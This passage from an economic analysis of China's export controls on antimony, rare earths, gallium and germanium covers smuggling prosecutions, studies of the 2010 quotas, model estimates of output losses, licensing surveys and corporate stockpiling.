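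| Shenzhen case, February to March 2025 | More than 166 tonnes of antimony ingots | 12 years and a 1 million yuan fine for the leader; four months to five years for 26 others |
| Anhui Guangzhi, August 2023 to December 2024 | More than 9.3 tonnes of germanium and gallium, worth about 57 million yuan | 8 million yuan fine for the company; ten years for its legal representative and eight for its sales manager |

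Chambers' *Import and Export Criminal Cases* reports that the court in the 325-tonne case convicted the smugglers, the logistics company that handled the customs paperwork, and the staff responsible. Convicting service providers raises handling costs for every smuggler, because careful freight companies will charge more or refuse suspicious cargo.

The Star's *Chinese court sentences 27 people for smuggling antimony ingots* (2025) reports that the leader in the Shenzhen case worked with smugglers abroad to move antimony without licences. Customs seized more than 96 tonnes, or 58% of the total. At the prices Caixin gives for December 2025, about $23,000 a tonne in China and $36,000 in Europe, smugglers would break even if they lost 36% of their metal. A group that lost 58% would have lost money at those prices, even without counting the prison sentences. But courts hear only the cases that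 investigators discover, so the 58% is weak evidence of the share of all smuggled antimony that customs seizes.

Anhui Guangzhi, an established company, obtained some of its export licences by deception and disguised some shipments under false product names. A Guangzhou court sentenced the company and three of its people on 25 June 2026, the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) reports. The case resembles Pitt's account of Indonesian rubber, in which legal trade provided cover for smuggling. The company's fine was about 14% of the value of the goods, while Applied Materials paid a fine of twice the value in the United States. Prison sentences are the main deterrent in China.

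These cases involved about 500 tonnes of material over some 20 months, while the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in five months. The reports of the judgments do not give the final destinations, so it is not known how much of the smuggled metal went to the United States.

Enforcement widened in 2026. By late May at least 11 companies had been penalised that year for exporting rare earths or other critical minerals without a licence, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026), citing Caixin. They typically declared controlled goods under the codes for ordinary ones. The magnets with 1.2% dysprosium belonged to one of these companies, a maker of superhard materials that paid a 910,000 yuan fine. Some offenders may have misread the rules, and Chambers warns that the authorities sometimes treat goods whose status is unclear as controlled.

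Since 1 July 2026 the Commerce Ministry has invited the public to report violations. Its Announcement 26 (2026) offers possible rewards to informants who give their names, and lighter penalties to companies that report themselves. Reportable acts include sending minerals through third countries, helping a buyer evade the rules, and agreeing without permission to a foreign government's request for an inspection related to the mineral controls. *China's new front in rare earth export violations* (Xu, 2026) notes that the scheme followed the arrest of two Japanese nationals over alleged smuggling.

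### Third-country trade after May 2025

China's recorded antimony exports stayed very low after the campaign began. SMM's *China's antimony oxide exports in December continued to rise MoM* (2026) reports that oxide exports to all countries were near zero from May to October 2025, then reached 302 tonnes in November and 382 tonnes in December. SMM's *China's Antimony Ore Imports Surpass 10,000 Tons in April 2026* (2026) reports that they fell again to 193 tonnes in May 2026. Declared exports of Chinese oxide were now too small to supply an American trade of the size Reuters found, which averaged nearly 770 tonnes a month.

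That rules out one route but not others. Chinese antimony export figures exclude undeclared cargo, and a Thai plant could continue with ore or with metal already outside China. The Reuters figures for Thai shipments also end in May 2025, when the campaign began, so they cannot show whether it worked. Chinese officials evidently did not consider the problem solved, since they held another enforcement meeting in May 2026, and third-country routing was among the offences on the tip-off list that June.

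Ore shipments suggest that the incentive to keep antimony out of China had weakened by spring 2026. China imported about 10,972 tonnes of antimony ore and concentrate in May, with Thailand the largest source, according to SMM's *In May, China’s imports of other antimony ores and concentrates decreased MoM* (2026). Traders attributed the high imports to a narrower gap between Chinese and foreign prices. Ore that returned to Chinese smelters could no longer be made into oxide in Thailand, so a decline in Thai sales to America at that point could reflect prices as much as enforcement.

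American civilian buyers have had less need for intermediaries since China suspended its ban in November 2025, which further complicates the comparison. The enforcement campaign is easiest to judge from June to October 2025, when it was under way and the ban was still in force. Even then, a fall in American imports could reflect buyers' stockpiling that spring. If Thai and Mexican shipments to America fell at the same time as those countries' unexplained supply of antimony, that would be stronger evidence that enforcement had closed the route.

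## Causal studies and economic models: what restrictions did and what longer ones could do

Trade figures can show that shipments fell after a control began, but some of the fall might have happened anyway. To estimate what a control caused, economists compare the goods, industries or companies it affected with similar ones it didn't affect, preferably over several years. China's controls of 2023–25 are too recent for studies of their long-term effects, so much of the evidence comes from the limits China placed on rare earth exports in 2010.

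### The rare earth restrictions of 2010

China mined 98% of the world's rare earths in 2009, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). China had been cutting its export quota by about 12% a year since 2005. In July 2010 it cut the quota for the second half of the year by 72%, citing illegal mining and pollution. In September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near disputed islands. Japan detained the captain, and reports followed that China had stopped rare earth shipments to Japan, which relied on China for 80–90% of its supply. China raised export taxes on some rare earth products in January 2011 and added quotas on rare earth alloys by May.

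Prices peaked in mid to late 2011, after terbium and europium had risen tenfold and cerium 45-fold. The quota may explain why cerium's price rose most, even though it is one of the more plentiful rare earths. If exporters wanted an extra $50 for every kilogram of quota they used, a metal that had cost $5 would cost 11 times as much, while one that had cost $500 would cost only 10% more. Terbium's rise needs another explanation, and hoarding may be part of it, since some companies refused to sell their stocks for fear of running out.

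Alfaro and colleagues estimate that between 2010 and 2012 rare earths ready for export at a Chinese port cost three times as much as at the factory gate. At that price gap, a smuggler could lose 67% of shipments and still break even. Aguilar and colleagues list "endemic smuggling" among the reasons why rare earths kept reaching countries that China had supposedly cut off. In November 2026, the price gaps for dysprosium and terbium were several times wider than the 2010–2012 gap.

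A threefold gap is also much smaller than the price rises of 10 to 45 times. Unless the gap was far wider at the peak than on average, prices inside China must have risen steeply too. China had cut its domestic production quota by 20% in 2010, so Chinese buyers may also have faced a shortage.

The wider economic damage was small. Japanese companies brought forward designs they had already developed, recycled rare earths and stopped using them in less valuable products. The Japanese government paid for stockpiles and new sources of supply. In 2012 Hitachi presented a motor without rare earths, and Aichi presented a magnet without dysprosium. New mines and refineries took longer to help. A plant in Malaysia began production in 2013, while the Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, went bankrupt and resumed work only in 2018.

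The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2012. China argued that it was conserving a natural resource that could run out. A WTO panel rejected this defence and ruled against China in 2014. China dropped the quotas in 2015 and required export licences instead.

WTO rules generally prohibit limits on export quantities but allow exceptions, including one for national security, as Sivathas and Ngov explain in *Export restrictions and trade in critical mineral green products for clean energy*. China gave national security as a reason for its April 2025 controls, so the 2014 ruling on conservation does not settle whether they are lawful.

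### Patents and exports in the industries that needed rare earths

In a study revised in March 2026, Alfaro and colleagues examined what happened to foreign manufacturers after the 2010 restrictions. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. For example, suppose annual export growth fell from 6% to 5% after 2010 in industries that depend on rare earths, and from 6% to 4% in other industries. Growth fell by one percentage point less in the dependent industries, so the estimated effect of the restrictions would be a one-point gain in their annual export growth.

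In practice, they gave each industry a score for its exposure to the shortage instead of dividing industries into two groups:

Exposure = sum over rare earths of (value needed per dollar of final sales × difficulty of replacement)

The value of rare earths an industry needs includes those in the parts it buys. American battery makers needed $6.93 of rare earths for every $1,000 of final sales, and makers of vehicle parts needed 41 cents. The difficulty score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects experts' assessments of how hard each rare earth was to replace with the technology available in 2008. Dysprosium is harder to replace than samarium, so an industry that used dysprosium counted as more exposed than one that used the same value of samarium.

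The study covers the 50 largest economies from 2002 to 2018. To measure innovation, Alfaro and colleagues collected about 30,000 rare earth patents. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to match the patents to industries and identify those that would save or replace rare earths. In one of these patents, the Korean company Daesung Electric described a position sensor that needed no rare earth magnet and cited the recent price rise as the reason for the design.

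Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, which adds up to about 3% over nine years. The export gain came mainly from larger quantities, not higher prices. Exposed industries in China, where rare earths were plentiful, showed no clear gain in patents or exports.

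The estimated gain in exports was large in Japan, smaller and less certain in Europe, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the United States. When Alfaro and colleagues compared each foreign industry with the same industry in China, they found significant gains in all three.

Electric cars and wind turbines, which use rare earth magnets, also grew rapidly in these years. They probably did not cause the increase in patents, because it faded after China lifted its quotas in 2015, when growth in these industries should have sustained it. The study also adjusts for each industry's total patents, foreign demand and subsidies from before the restrictions. It does not adjust for later subsidies, so the estimates may include the effects of programmes that governments started in response, such as Japan's.

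The estimates compare industries with one another, so they cannot show that the restrictions made any country richer; exposed industries may only have lost less than others, as in the example above. The exposure scores also use American data and leave out the europium and terbium used in lamps and screens.

The main limitation in applying the 2010 results to export licensing is that companies were reacting to quotas, taxes and a reported halt in shipments. A manufacturer with a three-year general licence has much less reason to redesign its motor than one that cannot buy dysprosium. The results are therefore a better guide to how buyers will respond if they are refused licences than if they receive them.

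### Whether licensing reduces trade as much as a ban

Sivathas and Ngov studied export restrictions around the world from 2009 to 2022. They followed 242 minerals and mineral products used in clean energy, from copper ore to solar cells, in the years before and after a government restricted them. Their event study compared each restricted product with other products from the same country and with the same product from other countries.

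Restrictions reduced the quantity exported by an average of 11.8%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 24% to a rise of 2%. The value of exports fell by about 4%, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Taken at face value, the two averages imply that the price per unit rose by about 9%.

The effect was much larger for raw minerals. For ores and similar products alone, Sivathas and Ngov's estimate implied that quantity fell by about 54%, with far less statistical uncertainty. Exports of raw materials whose buyers find it hard to change suppliers fell by about 30%, though this result is again only weakly significant.

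None of these figures isolates the effect of licensing. The study uses a single variable for seven kinds of restriction: bans, licensing requirements, quotas, tariff quotas, taxes, requirements to supply the home market, and other export measures. Suppose half of the restrictions were bans that cut exports by 20% and half were licensing requirements that cut them by 4%. The average cut would be 12%, and it would still be 12% if the two figures were swapped. A separate estimate for each kind would help, but a licensing requirement can mean automatic approval in one country and a near-ban in another. The study period also ended before China began licensing gallium and germanium exports in 2023.

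### What investors expected

Share prices react to news within hours, so they can show what investors expect long before trade or patent data are available. Ostry (2026), in *Chokepoint*, used news articles from 2021 to 2025 to identify unexpected changes in rare earth supply, then examined the share prices of 5,800 companies. Bad supply news caused significant, lasting falls in the share prices of companies exposed to rare earths, especially in the battery, semiconductor and motor industries. News of Chinese trade restrictions had a particularly strong effect compared with news about production.

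This is compatible with the faster export growth after 2010, because a company can sell more and still earn less. A carmaker that pays more for magnets and spends heavily on redesigning its motors may keep its foreign customers while its profits fall. Investors may also have expected further restrictions, which would lower share prices even if the first restriction did little damage.

The effects of news about minerals are hard to separate from those of other news during a trade war. China announced its April 2025 controls shortly after the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners, and carmakers' shares would probably have fallen on the tariff news alone. The effects of events such as mine accidents are easier to isolate, but they cannot show how investors react to licensing.

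### How paperwork split the market for Congolese tin

A paperwork requirement can change prices even when it does not limit quantities. Tin from the Democratic Republic of the Congo is an example, though the rules there concerned the metal's origin, not export licences. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies listed on American stock exchanges to disclose whether their products contained tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold from Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profited from mining. Companies could still legally buy these metals.

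After the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the detailed rule in August 2012, almost all recorded Congolese tin exports went to smelters in Malaysia and Thailand that took part in certification schemes. Direct exports to China nearly stopped. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank and the Huawei Shock on DRC Tin Exports* (Nagamori and Nishimura, 2026) cites research by Kazuyo Hanai, who found that Chinese buyers could get uncertified tin at discounts of 30–60%.

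A discount of this kind rewards false paperwork. If certified tin costs $100 and uncertified tin $70, a trader who attaches a false certificate to the cheaper tin breaks even when 30% of it is lost, the same percentage as the discount. In Congo, uncertified tin was cheaper, whereas gallium is expensive for buyers who cannot get a Chinese licence. In both markets, the price gap is the most a trader would pay for a document. Traders also falsely recorded Congolese tin as coming from the neighbouring Republic of the Congo, which has no commercial tin mines.

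Nagamori and Nishimura also estimated how strongly buyers responded to price. Before the rule, a 1% fall in the relative price of Congolese tin raised purchases by about 27%, which is consistent with buyers switching easily between sellers. After the rule, they found no clear response. Buyers seemed to choose tin for its certificate and stay with their suppliers when prices changed.

This pattern continued after the commission suspended enforcement of the rule in April 2017, and buyers began to respond to prices again only from mid-2019. Nagamori and Nishimura attribute the change to the American blacklisting of Huawei in May 2019, after which Chinese electronics companies rushed to secure tin from new sources. The timing fits this explanation, and the result holds when they account for China's falling tin imports from Myanmar, but other changes in 2019 could also have contributed.

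The evidence is limited for the years when the rule was in force. Export prices were mostly missing, so the study uses exchange rates to estimate how buyers responded to prices, with data from only three or four importing countries at a time. The 2012–17 estimate is compatible with a 1% price cut raising purchases by about 2%. The drop from 27% is still large enough to suggest that certification weakened price competition. If mineral licensing works the same way, buyers who have switched to approved suppliers may stay with them after a government relaxes its rules.

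### Why a tiny input can be costly to lose

No country has yet lost most of its rare earths for a year or more, so economists use models to estimate what would happen. The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and other inputs. This is the percentage by which the ratio of rare earths to other inputs falls when the relative price of rare earths rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 0.1, doubling that price reduces the ratio by only 7%. To halve the ratio, the price would have to rise about 1,000-fold.

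Aguilar and colleagues begin with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs:

Y = [α^(1/σ) × R^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, R is the quantity of rare earths, X is the quantity of everything else and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The share of spending that goes on rare earths is α (0.0003). If R falls to a fraction r of its normal level and X stays the same, the formula becomes simpler:

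Output as a share of normal = [α × r^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − α]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose the supply of rare earths halves and σ is 0.1. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −9, and 0.5 to the power of −9 is 512. Multiplying by 0.0003, the share of spending that goes to rare earths, gives about 0.154, so the sum in brackets is 1.153. Raising that to the power of −1/9 gives 0.984, so output falls by 1.6%.

The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

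| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if supply falls by 25% | Output lost if supply falls by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 1.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.36% | 23% |

At an elasticity of 0.8, companies can largely make up for the missing rare earths with other materials, different designs or more labour, but at 0.1 they mostly cannot. For example, a carmaker with half the magnets it needs cannot finish the rest of its cars by using more steel. Losses also grow much faster than the shortage. With an elasticity of 0.1, doubling the cut from 25% to 50% makes the loss nearly 40 times as large.

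The formula becomes unrealistic for very large cuts because it treats the whole economy as a single producer that uses rare earths. At an elasticity of 0.1, it implies that an 80% cut would eliminate about half of all output, even though Aguilar and colleagues estimate that only 4–7% of American output relies on rare earths. More detailed models therefore separate the industries that use rare earths from those that do not, such as hairdressing.

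### Forecasts for a longer restriction

Aguilar and colleagues simulated a partial Chinese restriction that cut exports for 18 months by as much as they fell in April and May 2025. They chose 18 months because Western companies had only a few months of stocks, while developing substitutes takes about two years. They used three models: the formula above, a model of the American economy with a central bank, and a model of trade between four regions and 44 industries. Their estimates of the loss in American output ranged from 0.3% to 0.6%.

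The second model estimates how a shortage would affect inflation. It assumes that the amount of rare earths available to American companies halves and their effective price rises by about 500%. Rare earths make up 1% of the materials used in the exposed industries, so the cost of those materials rises by 5%. Total costs in these industries rise by about 2.5%, and inflation there rises by two percentage points at first. Because the exposed industries account for only 7% of the economy, overall inflation is about 0.2 points higher after a year.

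The 500% figure matches a straight-line demand curve. With a constant elasticity, the price would have to rise about 1,000-fold. Neither figure is a market forecast, because before prices reached such levels, some factories would close and others would turn to substitutes they had previously rejected. But the difference means the inflation estimate could be too low if substitution is that difficult.

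With a near-total ban and almost no substitution, the estimated loss of American output rises to 1.7% in the trade model and 2.3–3.2% in the simple formula. Aguilar and colleagues think such a ban would be hard to enforce and would probably drive customers away from Chinese rare earths permanently.

*Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions*, a study for the International Monetary Fund by Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues (2026), simulated a larger cut of 80% in the supply of rare earths and magnets. At an elasticity of 0.015, representing the first year, GDP falls by 1.8% in Japan, 1.5% in the United States and 1.2% in Germany, and American vehicle production falls by 9%. At an elasticity of 0.8, representing more than five years, the average loss across six countries is 0.006% of GDP.

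Nearly all of the difference comes from how easily companies can replace rare earths with other materials. When Bogmans and colleagues lowered only this elasticity of substitution to 0.015 and left the others at 0.8, they got about 97% of the larger loss. Little evidence exists on its true short-run value, so the 1.5% figure for the United States is not a forecast but an estimate for a scenario in which substitution is almost impossible.

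Two other assumptions increase the losses. The simulation starts with rare earths already scarce and companies effectively paying 3.5 times the normal import price. The model also assumes that all the extra money buyers pay because of the shortage goes abroad. In reality, some of it would go to dealers and owners of old stock in the importing countries, as probably happened with gallium in Europe.

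The ranking of countries depends on how one measures GDP. Production that uses rare earths accounts for 2.5% of German GDP and 0.8% of American GDP. The United States still loses more than Germany in the main results, which measure GDP relative to import prices, because its vehicle and electronics industries have stronger links to the rest of the economy. When Bogmans and colleagues measure the volume of production instead, Germany loses 2.1% and the United States 1.5%. They assume that each industry uses rare earths as intensively as its American counterpart, which may be wrong for German or Japanese carmakers.

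### How innovation changes the forecasts

The smallest losses come from the model that Alfaro and colleagues built to go with their study of 2010. They assume that a Chinese export tax triples the price of rare earths abroad, and that companies then decide whether to invest in technology that uses rare earths more efficiently.

Inventors' incentive to find ways to save rare earths depends on the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and other inputs. Alfaro and colleagues estimate it at 0.77 for makers of transport equipment. At that value, tripling the relative price of rare earths cuts their use relative to other inputs by 57%. Relative spending on them therefore rises by 28%, which makes an invention that saves rare earths more valuable. In textiles, where the estimate is 1.39, the same price rise reduces relative spending by about 35%, so inventors have less to gain.

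In this model, GDP outside China falls by 0.01–0.03% if technology adapts and by 0.04–0.08% if it does not. Innovation abroad also shrinks China's gain, from about 0.15% of GDP to 0.06%. The model is not independent evidence that innovation was strong after 2010, because Alfaro and colleagues chose one of its settings to match the patent results.

They also simulated a 20% cut in China's supply of rare earths without an export tax, and found that it too made China poorer. Unlike the tax, a cut in supply also raises the price inside China. Licensing that keeps metal inside China is closer to the tax.

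| Scenario | Elasticity of substitution | Loss of output or GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Alfaro and colleagues: foreign price triples, technology adapts | 0.77–1.39, depending on the industry | 0.01–0.03% outside China |
| Alfaro and colleagues: foreign price triples, technology fixed | 0.77–1.39, depending on the industry | 0.04–0.08% outside China |
| Aguilar and colleagues: partial cut for 18 months | 0.10 in two of the three models | 0.3–0.6% in the US |
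| Aguilar and colleagues: near-total ban | Very low | 1.7–3.2% in the US |
| Bogmans and colleagues: 80% cut, first year | 0.015 | 1.5% in the US |
| Bogmans and colleagues: 80% cut, after five years or more | 0.8 | 0.006% on average in six countries |

The elasticities differ partly because they cover different lengths of time. A factory cannot redesign a motor in a month, but it may be able to in three years. They also describe different kinds of substitution. The estimate of 0.77 covers the whole transport equipment industry, so it includes customers who buy a petrol car because electric ones have become expensive. The 0.10 figure comes from research on how demand for individual rare earths responds to price in the short run.

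The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates much smaller losses than the 1.5% in the IMF study. Aguilar and colleagues cite its estimate of nearly $4.5 billion, or about 0.015% of American GDP, for a Chinese disruption of samarium. This is the largest figure they give for a single rare earth. The estimates for terbium and dysprosium are $1.8 billion and $1.6 billion.

The USGS figures weight each loss by the probability of the disruption, so a 10% chance of losing $45 billion, for example, counts as $4.5 billion. The agency also studied one mineral at a time, whereas Bogmans and colleagues modeled a cutoff of all rare earths together. Adding up the separate figures would not make the two studies comparable, because a motor factory that could manage without dysprosium by using more terbium could not do so if it lost both.

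Some widely quoted figures measure production at risk, not losses. The International Energy Agency estimates that rare earth controls could put $6.5 trillion of production outside China at risk, according to *Study*, a news item from the National Association of Manufacturers, an American trade group. Such figures can include the full value of goods that contain very little rare earth. In an example from Bogmans and colleagues, a $100,000 truck with a rare earth catalyst counts as $100,000 of exposed output. The loss would be that large only if the maker had no stocks or substitutes and could not build the truck.

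Mineral shortages tend to do less immediate damage than oil shortages. *The Differential Impacts of Critical Mineral Prices and Oil Prices* (Concordel, Ho and Knittel, 2026) finds that rising mineral prices cause smaller and more gradual output losses than rising oil prices, but larger changes in investment. A driver needs more fuel every week, while the magnets in an existing car keep working for years.

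The severe rare earth scenarios depend heavily on magnets, which account for about 70% of the American production at risk in the IMF study. Chinese magnet exports recovered within months, so licensing has so far been much milder for carmakers than the modeled 80% cut. But a company that needs yttrium oxide may already face a shortage that severe.

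## Surveys, licence records and stocks: delays and stockpiling of minerals

Whether a company gets yttrium or magnets from China depends on how officials handle its supplier's licence application and how long the company can wait. China does not release firm-level licence data, as Evenett points out, so the evidence comes from officials' remarks, surveys by business lobbies and the little that companies and governments disclose about their stocks.

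### How many applications succeed

In September 2025 the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, which lobbies for European companies there, was following about 140 applications to export rare earths. Table.Media's *Survey* (2025) reports that China had approved 19 of 141, or 13%, while Arise News reports the chamber president's estimate of about 25%. Companies had the most reason to tell the chamber about stuck applications, so both figures probably understate the approval rate for all applicants.

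European officials reported higher approval rates. The EU trade commissioner put the rate at 50% in October 2025, and officials put it at about 75% in December, according to Evenett. Neither figure comes with the number of applications or separates refusals from pending applications.

An approval rate can rise simply because time passes. Suppose exporters had filed the same number of applications every month since April 2025, and officials had approved each one three and a half months after it was filed. They would have approved 50% of all applications by the end of October and 61% by the end of December, with no change in the process. A rise to 75% therefore suggests some real improvement, if both figures cover everything filed since April.

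In reply to European complaints, China's Commerce Ministry said it had approved compliant applications for civilian use in good time (Wang, 2025, *Ministry*). The ministry and the companies may be measuring different periods, because the official limit of 45 working days doesn't include the weeks a supplier spends correcting its forms before the ministry accepts them.

According to the European Chamber's *Statement on China's Export Controls on Rare Earth Elements* (2025), Chinese officials seemed in June 2025 to be approving the most urgent licence applications first, using information from European industry. This probably kept some factories open. It also means that a company with full warehouses could wait longer than one about to stop production, which weakens the incentive to stockpile.

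A mineral's total exports can recover while some buyers still get none. *China's export controls* (Wübbeke, 2025) examined 15 controlled materials and found that scandium exports had risen above their earlier level. A few months later, American chip companies were struggling to get licences for scandium, which they need for 5G chips, according to *Chipmakers still suffering from rare earth shortages, says report* (Tom's Hardware). One US official believed China was targeting the semiconductor industry.

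### Waiting times and documents

The European Chamber surveyed its members from 6 to 24 November 2025, and 131 companies answered, according to Fatiguso in *China, export controls weigh on foreign companies*. Porylo reports in *China Export Controls Concerning* that 40% of these companies said approvals took longer than the official limit, and 40% said the controls had added more than two months to delivery times. The official limit is 45 working days, or nine weeks, so a delivery can arrive two months late even when the ministry meets its deadline.

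Goods can also be delayed after the ministry has decided. The US-China Business Council's *Flash Survey* of American companies traced export delays largely to local problems, including inconsistent customs inspections and uneven performance of the ministry's own system. In April 2026, the European Chamber (2026) reported only marginal improvement over the previous year and warned that licensing could still take several months.

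The Chinese supplier files the application, but the foreign customer provides much of its contents, including the end-use declaration, technical specifications and supporting documents. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at Taylor Wessing who advises European applicants, lists incomplete or inconsistent paperwork among the most common causes of delay. The ministry has offered a "green channel" for exports to the European Union, but in April 2026 Zhou was still telling clients to plan for the standard waiting time.

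In the November survey, 11% of companies were concerned about disclosing sensitive intellectual property, according to Daily Sabah (2025). The chamber itself went further, warning that the technical details in licence applications let Beijing map foreign dependence on Chinese supplies by individual company, product and component, according to The Star's *Brussels must resist ‘passive’ role in US-China trade war, EU chamber urges* (2026).

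The survey's largest cost figures may include the cost of rules that never took effect. One company expected extra costs that could exceed €250 million, and another put its extra costs at around 20% of its 2025 global revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Europeans Tally Huge Costs of China’s Controls on Critical Goods* (2025). The chamber had designed the survey to measure the effects of the October 2025 rules, which China suspended on the survey's second day.

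### Who answers the surveys

Companies gave similar answers in two larger surveys that asked in early 2026 whether China's controls had affected them. *Member Survey 2026* (Sullivan, 2026) reports the results for the US-China Business Council, which has around 270 members. *La confianza empresarial en China mejora, pero persisten desafíos* (Swissinfo, 2026) covers the European Chamber's annual survey.

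| Survey | Dates | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Chamber, flash survey | 6–24 November 2025 | 131 | 40% had approvals that took longer than the official limit |
| European Chamber, annual survey | January–April 2026 | 549 | 32% said the controls had affected them or their suppliers |
| US-China Business Council | February–March 2026 | 175, of which 158 answered this question | 36% said Chinese controls and sanctions had affected them |

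The samples are much smaller for the more specific questions. Only 49 American companies rated their access to controlled goods, and most called it fair. A question about finding other suppliers drew 38 answers. Of these companies, 11 (29%) were actively moving to suppliers outside China, 47% were looking but had found no workable alternative, and the rest were not seriously trying.

All three surveys cover companies that belong to a lobby and do business in China. The European Chamber's members include BMW, Volkswagen and Nokia. A small German motor factory that buys Chinese magnets through a distributor has little reason to join, though it may find licensing harder than BMW does. Both organisations also want China to make licensing easier. Companies with problems are more likely to answer a survey about export controls, so the annual surveys, which companies also answer for other reasons,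 are a better guide to how common the problems are.

Company filings in Japan show that worry can spread before damage is measurable. The Spokesman-Review's *Corporate Japan’s rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* reports that nearly 200 filings to the Tokyo Stock Exchange in May and June 2026 mentioned rare earths, and over two-thirds of them warned that export controls were hurting the business or might hurt it. Yet the watchmaker Citizen, which had issued one of these warnings, told Reuters that its production and earnings were unaffected. The Bank of Japan's Tankan, a quarterly survey of business confidence, also showed high confidence at the time, but it measures general conditions, so a shortage of one metal at a few dozen factories would barely affect it.

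### General licences since December 2025

China issued its first general licences for rare earths around the start of December 2025. JL Mag, a magnet maker, received them for nearly all of its clients, and two competitors, Ningbo Yunsheng and Beijing Zhong Ke San Huan, received them for some. These details come from one unnamed source in a Reuters story carried in Asia Financial's *China Launches First Lot of Simpler Rare Earth Export Licences*. The source also said that only large Chinese rare-earth companies could apply. The Commerce Ministry confirmed on 18 December that it had approved some applications but gave no figure (MOFCOM, 2025).

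A general licence typically lasts a year and covers a set volume for a named customer. Sullivan reports that the volumes follow past shipments and that rigid quarterly caps make the licences less useful. If a motor factory bought 40 tonnes of magnets last year, for example, its supplier's licence might allow 10 tonnes a quarter. If the factory needs 14 tonnes in one quarter before a product launch, it must take the other 4 from its own stock or wait for an ordinary licence. If its need for magnets grows by 25%, it will be 10 tonnes short over the year. A new factory has no past shipments for officials to base a volume on.

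These terms may also encourage stockpiling. If next year's volume depends on this year's purchases, a buyer has a reason to take its full allowance even when business is slow and store what it doesn't need. The quarterly caps limit how fast it can build up stocks. In theory, general licences should reduce stocks overall, but this is hard to test because companies rarely publish inventory records.

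A European Chamber position paper from September 2025, quoted in Fortune (2025), found that small and medium-sized firms in particular still faced significant disruption even before general licences arrived. According to Evenett, these licences favour established producers and their regular clients, while smaller producers face the same application process as before. A foreign buyer whose Chinese supplier is too small to qualify now has a reason to move its orders to a larger one.

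Distributors have not reliably made up for lost direct supply. American chip companies bought most of their scandium through other firms, but a Chinese exporter must still name the final user to get a licence. Tom's Hardware reports that by February 2026 some suppliers of rare-earth materials had turned away new clients because they were short of stock. Small buyers who lose direct supply and turn to such firms are likely to be served after existing customers.

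Companies in the US-China Business Council's *REE Export Flash Survey* reported that flows of rare-earth products had improved overall since October 2025, though the gains varied by product, company and licence type. Sullivan's respondents still described some rare earths as nearly unobtainable.

The licences are also still subject to negotiation. In October 2026 the ministry offered to keep making approvals easier for Europe and, in return, asked Europe to help settle licence cases involving Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). The first one-year licences were due to expire in December 2026, so established buyers also have to renew.

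### What companies held in reserve

Evenett writes that some manufacturers had only about a week's supply of magnets when the April 2025 controls began, while Aguilar and colleagues put Western companies' stocks of rare earths at a few months. If a company's supplier applied for a licence on 4 April and got an answer on the last permitted day, the company would have waited until about 6 June. A company with a week's supply could have kept working until then only if enough magnets were already at sea.

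On 6 June the European Chamber reported that the licensing process was disrupting production lines in Europe and elsewhere. Suzuki stopped making one model in Japan, and Indian carmakers cut output. Stocks and goods in transit had delayed the disruption by weeks, but that was not long enough for many companies. Carmakers then doubled or tripled their orders from a German magnet maker, and the shortage led companies to build larger stocks.

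American buyers seem to have prepared better for a germanium shortage. Imports of germanium metal in 2023 and 2024 exceeded the 2021–22 average by a total of about 16 tonnes, more than a year's normal imports. In 2025 they fell about 6.5 tonnes below that average. If companies kept using the metal at the old rate and got the same amount from recycling and other sources, they would still have had about 9.5 of the extra 16 tonnes at the end of 2025. The calculation is rough, and annual totals can't show whether buyers rushed to import in July 2023, between the announcement and the start of licensing.

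Graphite is a better test of early buying because monthly records show exports rising just before licensing began. Chinese exports of flake graphite then fell to 17,894 tonnes in January–May 2024, down 43% from a year earlier, Fastmarkets reports. The shortfall was about 13,700 tonnes, or just over two months of exports at the 2023 rate. Early buying could explain the whole shortfall only if customers had stored that much during the six weeks' notice. The controls themselves and weak demand probably explain the rest.

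Buyers who wait until a shortage to stockpile may find no supply available. In April 2025, after China had banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States, an analyst at the consultancy CRU told S&P Global (2025) that people were "buying as much as they can get their hands on". But American imports of gallium and germanium materials had fallen from 575 tonnes in December 2024 to 367 tonnes in February 2025. Two months of data are weak evidence of a trend, but they show that a rush to buy does not necessarily add to a country's stocks.

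Yttrium buyers had no notice before licensing began. China exported 17 tonnes to the United States in the following eight months, compared with 333 tonnes in the eight months before, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Aerospace companies started rationing yttrium. Shipments reached 20 tonnes in February 2026 alone, but that was still less than a third of the January 2025 figure. Evenett recorded no yttrium exports to the United States in the same period because he counted only metal, so the shipments CSIS counted were presumably oxide or other compounds.

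In Japan, Satoru Yoshida of Rakuten Securities told Reuters that the shortage hit some industries harder than others because companies had stockpiled different amounts before China tightened its controls. The credit-rating agency Moody's warned in July 2026 that inventories and limited disclosure might at first mask the effect of the controls on European companies' finances, according to Antena 3's *China pregătește noi restricții la exporturi*.

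### Government reserves in Japan and the United States

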